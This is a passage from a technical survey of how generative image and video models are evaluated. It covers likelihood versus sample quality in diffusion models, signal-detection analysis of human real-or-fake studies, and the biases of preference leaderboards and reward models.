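q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 c(x).

The same inequality applies, so the new model again loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood, but 99% of its samples now look like real photographs. The table shows the results for a density estimator g that scores 2.50 bits per dimension.

| Model | Bits per dimension on test images | What most samples look like |
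|---|---|---|
| g alone | 2.500 | Whatever g produces |
| 1% g, 99% noise | At most 2.502 | Static |
| 1% g, 99% near-copies | At most 2.502 | Photographs from the training set |
| Near-copies alone | About 650 | Photographs from the training set |

Any density estimator can thus be modified to produce realistic samples with almost no loss of likelihood. The third row also shows that a held-out test, which easily detects a pure lookup table, misses a model that behaves like one 99% of the time.

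In 2013, Gerhard and colleagues found that people tended to mistake samples for pieces of real images more often when the models that produced them had higher likelihoods. Theis and colleagues reply that the study used small image patches and that all its models were trained to minimise KL divergence, so the correlation may disappear for other kinds of models.

### Why the noisy mixture is still useful

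Theis and colleagues defend likelihood even though it barely changes when 99% of a model's samples are noise. They argue that the noisy mixture would still work very well for many tasks other than generating images from scratch.

Suppose a user wants to predict an unknown y from a known x. In classification, x is an image and y its label. In inpainting, x is the visible part of a picture and y the missing part. The mixture's prediction is

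q(y|x) = α g(y|x) + (1 − α) n(y|x),

where α is the probability, given x, that x came from the good component. By Bayes' rule,

α = 0.01 g(x) / (0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)) = σ(ln g(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Before anyone has seen x, the noise has 99% of the weight. Seeing x changes this completely, because real images are vastly more probable under g. If g scores 2.5 bits per dimension and uniform noise scores 8, the difference over a whole CIFAR-10 image is about 11,700 nats, against which ln 99 = 4.6 is negligible. The noise component's weight falls to about e^−11,707.

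Even if only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels is visible, and g's advantage there is just 2 bits per colour value, the noise component has a weight of only about 10^−27, so the mixture will fill in the rest of the picture almost exactly as g would. The mixture also compresses images almost as well as g, adding fewer than 7 bits to each file.

This defence works only when there is something to observe. If a user asks for a new image, there is no x to change the weights, and 99 out of 100 results are noise. For the mixture with near-copies, the good component still dominates when the visible pixels come from an unfamiliar picture. If they come from a training image, the copy component has by far the higher density, and the model fills the gap with a near-copy of the missing pixels.

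### Covering the data at the cost of the samples

The KL divergence is asymmetric, and the direction used for likelihood, KL(p‖q), averages log(p(x)/q(x)) over real data, where p is the data distribution and q is the model. This ratio grows without limit as the model's probability for a real image approaches zero, so the model must give some probability to every region where data occur. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this behaviour "mass-covering".

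The average log-likelihood is computed only over real images, so generated images that never occur in the data affect it only by taking probability away from real ones. A model that puts half its probability on images that are not photographs loses at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and one that puts 99% there loses the 4.61 nats of the mixture argument.

This matters when the model is too simple to match the data exactly. Suppose the data are numbers in two equally common clusters, centred on −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single Gaussian. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyses such cases. Minimising KL(p‖q) gives the Gaussian the overall mean and variance of the data. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages log(q(x)/p(x)) over the model's own samples, and minimising it fits the Gaussian to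 one cluster and misses the other.

| Model | KL(p‖q), nats | KL(q‖p), nats | Samples within 3 units of a cluster's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 10.05) | 1.6 | 18.2 | 29% |
| Narrow Gaussian (mean 10, standard deviation 1) | 99.3 | 0.7 | 99.7% |

The wide Gaussian scores almost 98 nats higher on likelihood than the narrow one, although 71% of its samples fall where there are practically no data. The narrow Gaussian produces excellent samples but misses half of the data. Averaging the two divergences would not solve the problem for photographs, because computing KL(q‖p) requires the true probability of each generated image, which nobody knows.

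Theis and colleagues ran a similar experiment in two dimensions, fitting one round Gaussian to a mixture of several. They compared KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q each are from their average. The Jensen–Shannon fit matched one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data. In theory GANs approximately minimise this divergence, although the objective in real training can be very different. One would expect such an objective to produce a GAN with convincing samples but missing kinds of digits, like the one that Wu and colleagues scored on MNIST.

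Spreading probability widely also has benefits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* argues that it lets a language model produce valid sentences that were not in its training data.

### The gap in real diffusion models

*Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compiles the bits per dimension and FID of many CIFAR-10 models. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. Four of the models have almost the same likelihood, at 2.98 or 2.99 bits per dimension, but their FIDs are 2.92, 6.35, 10.27 and 34.90.

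The main experiment used the diffusion models EDM (2022), which was designed for good-looking samples, and the variational diffusion model (VDM, 2021), which was designed for high likelihood. On CIFAR-10, EDM had 3.21 bits per dimension and an FID of 2.02. VDM had a much better likelihood, 2.64 bits per dimension, but a much worse FID of 9.37.

Esfandiari and colleagues joined EDM and VDM without further training. Both networks estimate how to remove noise from an image at a given noise level, so the combined model starts from pure noise with EDM and switches to VDM once the noise has fallen to a chosen level. The switch only requires matching the signal-to-noise ratio, since the two models number their noise levels differently.

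The switching point runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (the most noise). The table's second column gives it in grey levels out of 256, using the usual scale of −1 to 1 for colour values.

| Switch to VDM at | Noise at the switch (grey levels) | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet-32 bits per dimension | ImageNet-32 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (EDM only) | | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
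| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.63 | **2.01** | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 0.4 | 14 | **2.62** | 2.14 | **3.72** | 6.98 |
| 0.5 | 41 | **2.62** | 2.82 | **3.72** | **6.58** |
| 0.7 | 370 | 2.63 | 6.86 | **3.72** | 7.15 |
| From the start (VDM only) | | 2.64 | 9.37 | **3.72** | 9.85 |

Switching at 0.4 gives 2.62 bits per dimension and an FID of 2.14 on CIFAR-10, close to the best of both models. Switching at 0.3 gives 2.63 bits per dimension and an FID of 2.01, slightly better than each model on its stronger measure. On ImageNet-32, the combined model matches VDM's likelihood and has a lower FID than either model alone.

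In the row for 0.1, VDM handles only noise of less than half a grey level, which no viewer could see. Using VDM for that noise closes two-thirds of the likelihood gap between the models on CIFAR-10 but leaves the FID almost unchanged.

### Why invisible noise decides the likelihood

Consider one step of a diffusion model that reduces the noise in an image from a standard deviation of σ₁ to σ₂. To take this step, the network guesses what the clean image looks like. If its guess differs from the best possible one by e grey levels per colour value (root mean square), the step adds

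½ (1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²) e²

nats per colour value to the bound on the negative log-likelihood. The same error is therefore far more costly when there is little noise.

When a denoising step reduces the noise from 2 grey levels to 1, an error of one grey level adds 0.375 nats per value to the likelihood loss, or about 1,150 nats over a CIFAR-10 image. When a step reduces the noise from 200 grey levels to 100, the same error adds about 0.1 nats over the whole image. Even an error of 30 grey levels, which could move or deform an object, adds only about 100 nats at that stage.

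Appearance depends much more on the steps with a lot of noise. When the noise is 100 grey levels strong, only large shapes are visible, and the network determines the overall composition. If it puts a dog's legs in the wrong place, later steps will add convincing fur to the misplaced legs. The steps with little noise determine fine detail, such as the exact value of each pixel in a patch of grass. These values take many bits to record, but changing one by a single level makes no visible difference. Esfandiari and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on images with only 5 bits per colour value, which discards the finest detail, can improve visual quality.

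The likelihood bound contains these unequal weights. *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (2026) describes the weights on the network's noise predictions as very large at low noise levels and very small at high ones, and notes that many researchers drop them in training. Training without them puts more emphasis on coarse structure. According to *Generative Models* (2026), Nichol and Dhariwal found in 2021 that the few steps closest to the clean image contribute most to the bound.

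In another example from the same survey, the choice of how much fresh noise a diffusion model adds at each step affects likelihood more than sample quality. Two common choices give similar samples, and the difference between them shrinks as the number of steps grows, but a better choice can still improve the likelihood.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

A perfect model would have both a high likelihood and realistic samples. The two conflict because networks have limited capacity. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that training a network on its error in the clean image, the noise or the velocity of the denoising flow amounts to weighting the noise levels differently. When capacity is limited, these weights determine at which noise levels the network improves most.

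According to the analysis, giving low noise levels too little weight also harms samples. Measuring the error in the clean image gives these levels the least relative weight, and the paper's approximate theory predicts far worse samples from it than from measuring the error in the velocity. Fine detail matters to viewers, but much less than its weight in the likelihood bound would suggest.

The combined model of Esfandiari and colleagues avoids the conflict by using a separate network for each of two ranges of noise, so it has the parameters of two networks. They had to find the best switching point by trial and error, and it differed between the two datasets. They tested only small images and models that work directly on pixels. It is not yet known whether the method helps systems that generate compressed codes, as Stable Diffusion does.

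Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models*, improved both likelihood and sample quality with a new training objective. In ordinary training, a diffusion model learns the average direction towards a clean image at each step. Their method also learns the covariance, which describes how uncertain the step is and how errors in different pixels are related. They treat each step as a Gaussian with this mean and covariance and maximise the likelihood of the whole sequence of steps. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 3.15 to 3.03 and bits per dimension from 3.28 to 3.11.

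The improvement in FID is small, and the likelihoods come from the paper's own approximation and, according to the paper, are not directly comparable with other published figures. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, the method also took three to four times as long to train as the ordinary method and used two to three times as much memory. Still, the result is evidence that pursuing likelihood need not harm the samples.

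In existing models, high likelihood and good samples often conflict, but far from always. Shen and colleagues, whose model has the best reported likelihoods on ImageNet, observe that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs. But among models with similar likelihoods, theirs had both the best likelihood and the lowest FID. Another model in the comparison by Esfandiari and colleagues achieved 2.43 bits per dimension and an FID of 1.87 on CIFAR-10, though its training added a GAN objective and mirrored copies of the images.

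### Averaging several networks

In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model also produces better samples when its likelihood improves because its estimates are more accurate at every noise level. They used ensembles, a standard way to make predictions more accurate. They trained several diffusion networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then averaged the networks' estimates of the score at each denoising step. The score is the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest.

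The squared error of the networks' averaged output equals their average squared error minus the spread of their outputs, so the training loss after averaging never exceeds the networks' average loss. The paper proves that, for networks trained in the same way, each additional one lowers the expected loss or leaves it unchanged. Its measurements agreed with this, and the likelihood also improved.

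| | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 FID | FFHQ FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 24.20 |
| Best single network | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 21.7 |
| Averaged scores | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 23.44 |
| One network chosen at random for each image | | 4.93 | 20.36 |

The ensembles had five networks on CIFAR-10 and four on FFHQ, a set of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. The FIDs come from 10,000 generated images instead of the usual 50,000, which raises them.

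On CIFAR-10, the averaged scores gave a worse FID than the average single network. On FFHQ, they gave a slightly better FID than the average single network, but a worse one than the best. Choosing one network at random for each image did best on FFHQ. The authors suggest that this preserves the variety among the networks, which averaging blurs.

To explain this, they examined how the loss and the FID respond to small changes. During training, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, while the FID kept improving. When they added small random errors to a trained network's score, about as large as those an ensemble can remove, the FID varied greatly and unpredictably. The loss is therefore a poor guide to the FID in the range where averaging helps. Ensembling did improve the FID for weaker networks, trained for fewer steps, but as the networks got better, the benefit shrank and ensembling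 eventually made the FID worse.

### The most probable images are not typical ones

So far, likelihood has meant the probability that a model gives to real images. A model can also give a probability to the images it generates. The most probable of these are usually blurry or nearly blank, so they are not the most realistic.

The most probable outcome can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Its probability is about 10^−155, compared with about 10^−265 for any particular sequence with 700 heads. But only one sequence is all heads, while more than 10^263 have exactly 700 heads. Almost every sequence that occurs has between 650 and 750 heads. These sequences make up the typical set, the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average, here −0.611 nats per toss.

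A continuous example is a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, like the starting noise of a diffusion model for CIFAR-10. Its density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the centre grows as r to the power 3,071, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about √3,072 ≈ 55.4. Nearly all draws are therefore between 53 and 58 from the centre. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times that of a typical draw, yet the chance of drawing a point within half the typical distance is below 10^−424.

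A diffusion model learns to handle noise from the typical set, so it produces strange images when started at the centre of the noise distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that removing more and more of the starting noise, beginning with its coarsest patterns, made the images increasingly standard, with the subject in the middle. When no noise was left, the images were flat or striped and no longer resembled real ones.

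Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. Their method generates an image in the normal way down to a chosen noise level, then follows a path without further random noise towards the most probable clean image. The endpoint is exactly that image only if the data are Gaussian, but on CIFAR-10 none of the 512 ordinary samples compared at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the method's images.

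The search produced blank images when it started at high noise, cartoon-like drawings at moderate noise, and blurry pictures at low noise. None of the training sets contained cartoons. An outline filled with flat colour keeps the main shapes of a scene but removes the texture, which accounts for most of the bits.

Two further experiments by Karczewski and colleagues confirm this explanation. Blurring test photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They also found a 97% correlation between higher log-likelihood and smaller file size when the images were saved as PNGs, a common lossless format. That figure comes from 1,344 images, most of them blurred, some very strongly, and such a wide range of detail tends to make a correlation high. A follow-up paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), found a correlation of up to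 84% for a model that works on compressed images.

A likelihood corresponds to a code length, so its link with file size is unsurprising. Ben-Hamu and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that pasting a grey patch onto a picture raised its likelihood under a flow-based model. Several groups had also found that models can give higher likelihoods to images of a completely different kind than to their own training data. A high likelihood for a single image is therefore poor evidence that the image is realistic, or even that it is the kind of image the model was trained on.

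The "most probable image" also depends on how brightness is recorded. Switching to log brightness changes some images' densities more than others, so a different image can have the highest density, even though the chance of generating any particular kind of picture stays the same.

Images with very low densities are also poor. Karras and colleagues argued in 2024 that guidance, a common technique for improving samples, works by keeping a model away from improbable and often broken images. Karczewski and colleagues found in 2025 that realistic images lie between the two extremes, and that within this range a higher density means less detail. They used this to control detail with a modified sampler that steers an image towards a chosen log density while mostly preserving its content. The chosen density has to stay within the range of ordinary samples, because the network's estimates are accurate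 only for the kind of noisy images it was trained on.

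## Why are generated images still judged by eye, and how reliable is the judgement?

If a generator is meant to make pictures for people, its evaluation should measure how people see them. The mixture model that outputs static 99% of the time loses almost no likelihood, but anyone who looks at ten of its samples will notice the static. Viewers also catch faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a hand with six fingers, whereas an automatic score measures only what its formula covers.

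Judging by eye also has an ideal result that is known even when the data distribution isn't. If a model were perfect, its images would come from the same distribution as the real ones, so any viewer asked to tell them apart would do no better than chance. But a chance-level result doesn't show that a model is perfect, because the lookup table of training photographs gets the same result.

### Choosing which samples to show

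The simplest protocol is to look at a page of samples in a paper or announcement. This measures little, because readers don't know how many samples the researchers threw away. Suppose one in five of a model's outputs is convincing. If researchers generate ten images for each prompt and print the best, about 89% of the printed images will be convincing.

Selection can also happen inside the sampler. Many GANs use the truncation trick, which draws the starting noise only from near the centre of its distribution. This makes the images better on average but less varied.

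Evaluators can avoid hand-picking images by setting a selection rule in advance. The company Artificial Analysis ranks image models, and its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* specifies one image per prompt and a fixed random seed. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 images with each model and showed viewers a random selection.

### Real-or-fake trials

Zhou and colleagues designed two standard tests to replace improvised human evaluations. In the timed test, an image appears for between a tenth of a second and one second, and the viewer says whether it is real. The exposure gets shorter after consistently correct answers and longer after mistakes, until it settles near the shortest exposure at which the viewer is right about 75% of the time. For face images from StyleGAN, then a leading GAN, that exposure was 363 milliseconds with truncation and 241 without.

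The second version has no time limit. Each viewer judges 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the human error rate, the share of the 100 images that the viewer misclassifies. With 30 viewers per model, it cost about $60, compared with $360 for the timed version, and ranked the face models in the same order. StyleGAN's error rate was 27.6% with truncation, which improves image quality but reduces variety, and 19.0% without it. The score therefore reflected the better quality but not the lost variety.

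The error rate includes mistakes on real images because people also start to doubt genuine photographs as generators improve and the telltale signs of a fake disappear. For four GANs trained on small pictures of celebrities, viewers took 1.7%, 6.2%, 46.2% and 62.2% of the generated faces for real, and took 5.9%, 13.8%, 34.4% and 39.3% of the real faces, in the same order, for fakes.

The best of these GANs had an error rate of 50.7%. Zhou and colleagues call anything above 50% hyper-realism, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites later work in which people judged some generated faces to be human more often than they did real faces. The ideal score is 50%, because a higher error rate, such as 70%, would mean that viewers could tell the two kinds of image apart but mislabelled them.

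### Separating sensitivity from bias

An error rate mixes two things: how well people can tell the images apart, and which answer they tend to give when unsure. Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the hit rate, the share of generated images that people call generated, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of real images that they call generated. The sensitivity is

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F),

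where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.84) ≈ 1. The theory assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form one bell curve for real images and another for generated ones. The viewer answers "generated" when the impression passes a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and a change of threshold leaves it the same. The usual measure of the threshold is c = −(Z(H) + Z(F))/2, which is positive for someone who leans towards "real".

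This separation matters for *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) because its training session contained 50 generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught people to answer "generated" more often. That would raise hits and false alarms together, whereas d′ rises only if people get better at telling the images apart.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran an online test in which visitors judged whether 20 images, drawn from a pool of 120 pictures of men and women, were real or generated. The real images came from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. Pavão made the others with Midjourney v7, a commercial generator, using the real images' captions as prompts. Over 233 sessions, 165 people were right 53.8% of the time, with 55.8% accuracy on real images and 51.8% on generated ones.

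The hit rate is therefore 0.518 and the false-alarm rate 1 − 0.558 = 0.442, which gives

d′ = Z(0.518) − Z(0.442) ≈ 0.045 + 0.145 = 0.19.

The two bell curves are about a fifth of a standard deviation apart and overlap almost completely. An unbiased viewer would need a d′ of 1.35 to be right 75% of the time. The threshold c is 0.05, so these visitors had hardly any bias.

The effect is small but probably not luck, since 53.8% is about four standard errors above 50%. Scores varied more between sessions than guessing would produce, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points instead of 11, so some visitors were probably better than others. Accuracy also varied by image, from 26% to 87%. About 39 people judged each image, and chance alone would have kept nearly all the images between 33% and 75%.

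The main limit on the conclusion is how the generated images were chosen. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result by hand, arguing that people who post generated pictures also pick their best ones. That is fair for testing whether the public can be fooled, but the 51.8% applies to Midjourney images left after a person discarded the failures. Random samples would probably have been easier to spot, and more patient selection could have lowered the figure with the same model.

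Other generated portraits have been much easier to detect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,667 adults who saw photographs of faces and versions of the same faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The participants were right 85% of the time. People in their twenties averaged 88.5%, with a d′ of about 2.4, and people in their sixties averaged 65.9%. These participants had four practice images with feedback, and their pictures came from different generators than Pavão's, so neither result measures people's general ability to detect generated portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, the original report on this experiment, calls detection a moving target because viewers may learn new clues while the generators improve.

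Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. The most accurate, GPT-5.6-sol, classified 92.8% correctly, so the images evidently contained clues that many people missed. Claude Fable 5 had higher sensitivity than GPT-5.6-sol (a d′ of 3.4 against 3.1), but it classified only 88.6% correctly because it labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated.

### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

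*DF26*, subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether viewers could recognise silent five-second videos of people speaking in public that were made with seven recent generators. The viewers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones. The paper describes the second figure as "barely above chance".

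But the right comparison is 24.0%, the share of real clips that these viewers called fake, not 50%. If the generated clips had looked exactly like real ones, viewers would have called about 24% of them fake too. They called more than twice that share fake, and d′ is 0.77, four times the value for Pavão's portraits. Shykula and colleagues use the correct baseline in their supplement, for a version of the LTX 2.3 generator that starts from the first frame of a real video. Viewers called 25.2% of its clips fake, so they could not tell them from real ones.

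Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, divided 192 people into two groups. One judged everyday scenes and the other judged special ones, such as wars, disasters and political events. Both groups were right on about 80% of real images, but the first recognised 58.3% of generated images and the second only 39.6%. The second group still had some ability to tell the difference, even though 39.6% is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, because it called only 20.6% of real images generated.

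Li and colleagues conclude that people are better at judging everyday scenes than special ones, but the difference could also be due to the generators. All the special scenes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, both fairly new at the time, while the everyday set also included images from much older models, some of them GANs.

The participants also misjudged their own habits. In the special-scene group, 89% said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when they could not decide, but the group answered "real" about 70% of the time over the whole test.

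In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food or a dented car. Six generators each made one image per prompt, and the researchers kept every successful result instead of hand-picking. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but their recognition of generated images ranged from 93.0% for Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the lowest figure as indistinguishable from chance. However, participants also called 35.8% of the real photographs generated, so d′ for Gemini-3-Pro-Image was about 0.33, where chance would be 0. Because recognition varied so much between generators, overall accuracy depends as much on which generators are chosen as on the viewers.

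The table gives d′ for these tests, calculated from the pooled answers. The figures for Li and colleagues are for original images, before participants had any practice.

| Test | Generated images recognised | Real images called generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small celebrity faces, best GAN (Zhou and colleagues) | 37.8% | 39.3% | −0.04 |
| Hand-picked portraits (Pavão) | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
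| Evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 |
| Videos of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Special scenes (Li and colleagues) | 46.2% | 15.8% | 0.91 |
| Everyday scenes (Li and colleagues) | 64.9% | 18.4% | 1.28 |
| Portraits, adults of all ages (Kim and colleagues) | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 |

Viewers recognised fewer of the generated special scenes than of Pavão's portraits, yet their sensitivity was almost five times as high.

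Poor image quality also makes generated images harder to recognise. Li and colleagues sent their images through social media and messaging platforms several times, which compresses them and destroys detail. Recognition of generated special scenes fell to 23.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 20.9%, so d′ was only 0.08. After participants had seen a few examples, recognition of such images rose to 42.2%. Every participant saw the examples, so practice with the task may account for part of the gain.

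It is less clear whether looking longer helps. Pavão found that slower answers were more accurate. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, with 72.0% accuracy for the fastest fifth of answers and 60.6% for the slowest fifth. People take longer over difficult images, so these correlations don't show whether extra time improves accuracy. Testing that requires an experimenter to set the viewing time, as Zhou and colleagues did in their timed test.

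### When people can no longer tell

A real-or-fake test stops being useful for comparing models once viewers are close to chance. This happened early for simple images. Zhou and colleagues mention an experiment in which people could not distinguish generated handwritten digits from those in MNIST, although their error rate on the same model's CIFAR-10 images was only 21.3%. Two models with true error rates of 48% and 49% are hard to tell apart, because the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 judgements of each model, and a standard HYPE test collects 3,000.

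The usual replacement is a paired comparison, in which viewers see two images side by side and choose one. If one is real and the other generated, this is somewhat easier than judging them singly. A viewer with a d′ of 0.77 and no bias would be right 65% of the time on single images and 71% on pairs. The bigger advantage is that viewers can directly compare generated images from two models, even if each image would pass for real on its own.

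Researchers can also ask a narrower question than "Which is real?". *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people which of two images had the more realistic texture, meaning the fine structure of surfaces such as fur, cloth or skin, and used their 4,800 choices to rank the image sources. Texture is a sensible target because current generators often get the overall scene right but still differ from photographs in fine detail.

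### How votes become ratings

Public leaderboards use paired comparisons on a much larger scale, but they ask which image people prefer. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees an image from each of two models and votes for one. By December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* had collected more than 3.8 million votes on 37 models.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into ratings. It gives each generator a single number R and assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

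P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer then finds the ratings that give the recorded votes the highest log-likelihood. The probabilities depend only on the differences between ratings, so ratings from separate leaderboards are not comparable. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The Elo system, from chess, uses the same formula but updates the ratings after each vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where P is the winner's expected chance of winning and K is a setting. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1500, K is 64, and each beats the other once. After the first vote the ratings are 1532 and 1468. The lower-rated model then wins the second vote, gains 38 points because its win was less expected, and finishes about 12 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry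 fit to the same two votes would rate the models equally. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while Bradley–Terry has no such settings.

Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once and reports the ratings on the Elo scale. Its confidence intervals treat every vote as independent, and the company warns that they may be slightly too narrow because votes from the same person or on the same prompt can be correlated. Bradley–Terry also assumes that all voters' preferences fit on one scale. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could represent all three preferences.

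Score differences between the top models are often small. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, released in September 2026, has 1195 points and the older GPT Image 2 has 1171, which means voters would choose the newer model only 53% of the time. On LMArena in December 2025, the model in fifth place could have belonged anywhere from fourth to tenth. Companies still advertise their ranks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) also reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, equivalent to winning 61% of votes against it.

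### Preference is not realism

Unlike a real-or-fake trial, a preference vote has no fixed reference point. Raters may prefer generated images to real photographs, so a model can score better than the data it is supposed to imitate.

In their video study, Shykula and colleagues list Artificial Analysis ratings for the seven generators and report how often their own viewers recognised each one's clips. The table covers clips generated from text alone.

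| Video generator | Preference rating | Clips recognised as generated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1221 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1213 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 1212 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1185 | 75.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1120 | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1106 | 52.1% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1016 | 42.7% |

A high preference rating did not guarantee realism in this comparison. The generator that voters liked best made the videos that were easiest to recognise as generated, and the one they liked least made the hardest. Seven generators with roughly 100 to 130 answers each are too few to establish a rule. The ratings also cover many kinds of video, while the recognition test covered only people speaking.

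Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, looked for one cause of the difference. They asked people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Participants also rated how attractive they found each face. The researchers analysed data from 47 participants and compared only the two real photographs in each set, so generator quality could not affect the result. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were asked about "image fidelity/quality". The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

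Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo contests with the participants' rankings to see how this could affect a leaderboard. When less attractive real faces competed against more attractive generated ones, the generated faces finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When more attractive real faces competed against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The experiment did not vary attractiveness independently of other features. Good lighting, for example, could make a photograph seem both better and more flattering.

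The bias also appears in reward models, which are trained on human choices to predict which image people will prefer. Developers use these models to score and train image generators. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five reward models, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, where the correlation was 0.30. Its training data came from people whose instructions emphasised fidelity and agreement with the prompt.

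Optimising images for a reward model's score can override what the user asked for. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces with a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mannering and colleagues adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the reward model's score, predicted attractiveness rose to 0.87. They could remove much of the bias towards attractive faces with a simple correction to the scores. For one combination of reward model and generator, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

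Asking about realism instead may not remove the problem entirely. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment in which Makowski and colleagues briefly showed people real faces and asked which were AI-generated. More attractive faces seemed more real to them.

### What single images cannot show

Someone who judges images one or two at a time cannot tell what kinds of image a model never produces. The GAN that generated hardly any twos might do well in a real-or-fake test if each digit looked right. Copying is just as hard to notice. A viewer who saw 50 random outputs from a lookup table of 50,000 photographs would have only a 2.4% chance of seeing any picture twice.

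People can judge variety if they see whole sets of images, but the question has to be specific. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets was more diverse. They first used test sets with right answers they had decided in advance. For example, a set of apples of different colours should count as more diverse in colour than a set of different objects that all have the same colour.

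When people compared the diversity of image sets without being told which attribute to consider, they gave the intended answer only 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight. Random choice between "left", "right" and "equal" would give about 33%. The viewers may still have judged reasonably, since a set can be diverse in a sense other than the intended one. Naming the attribute raised the figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, the figure rose further, to 77.9%, when people first had to count the different colours or types in each set.

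Some of the remaining disagreements came from the test sets. One supposedly diverse set showed chairs of different materials, including metal, iron and aluminium, but several looked alike, so all the viewers counted only three or four types.

Albuquerque and colleagues then used the method with counting to compare five older generators on 86 object-attribute pairs. For each object, five people judged each of ten pairs of sets, and the most common answers decided which model won. The raters agreed closely with one another, and Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest in a statistical test on the number of wins.

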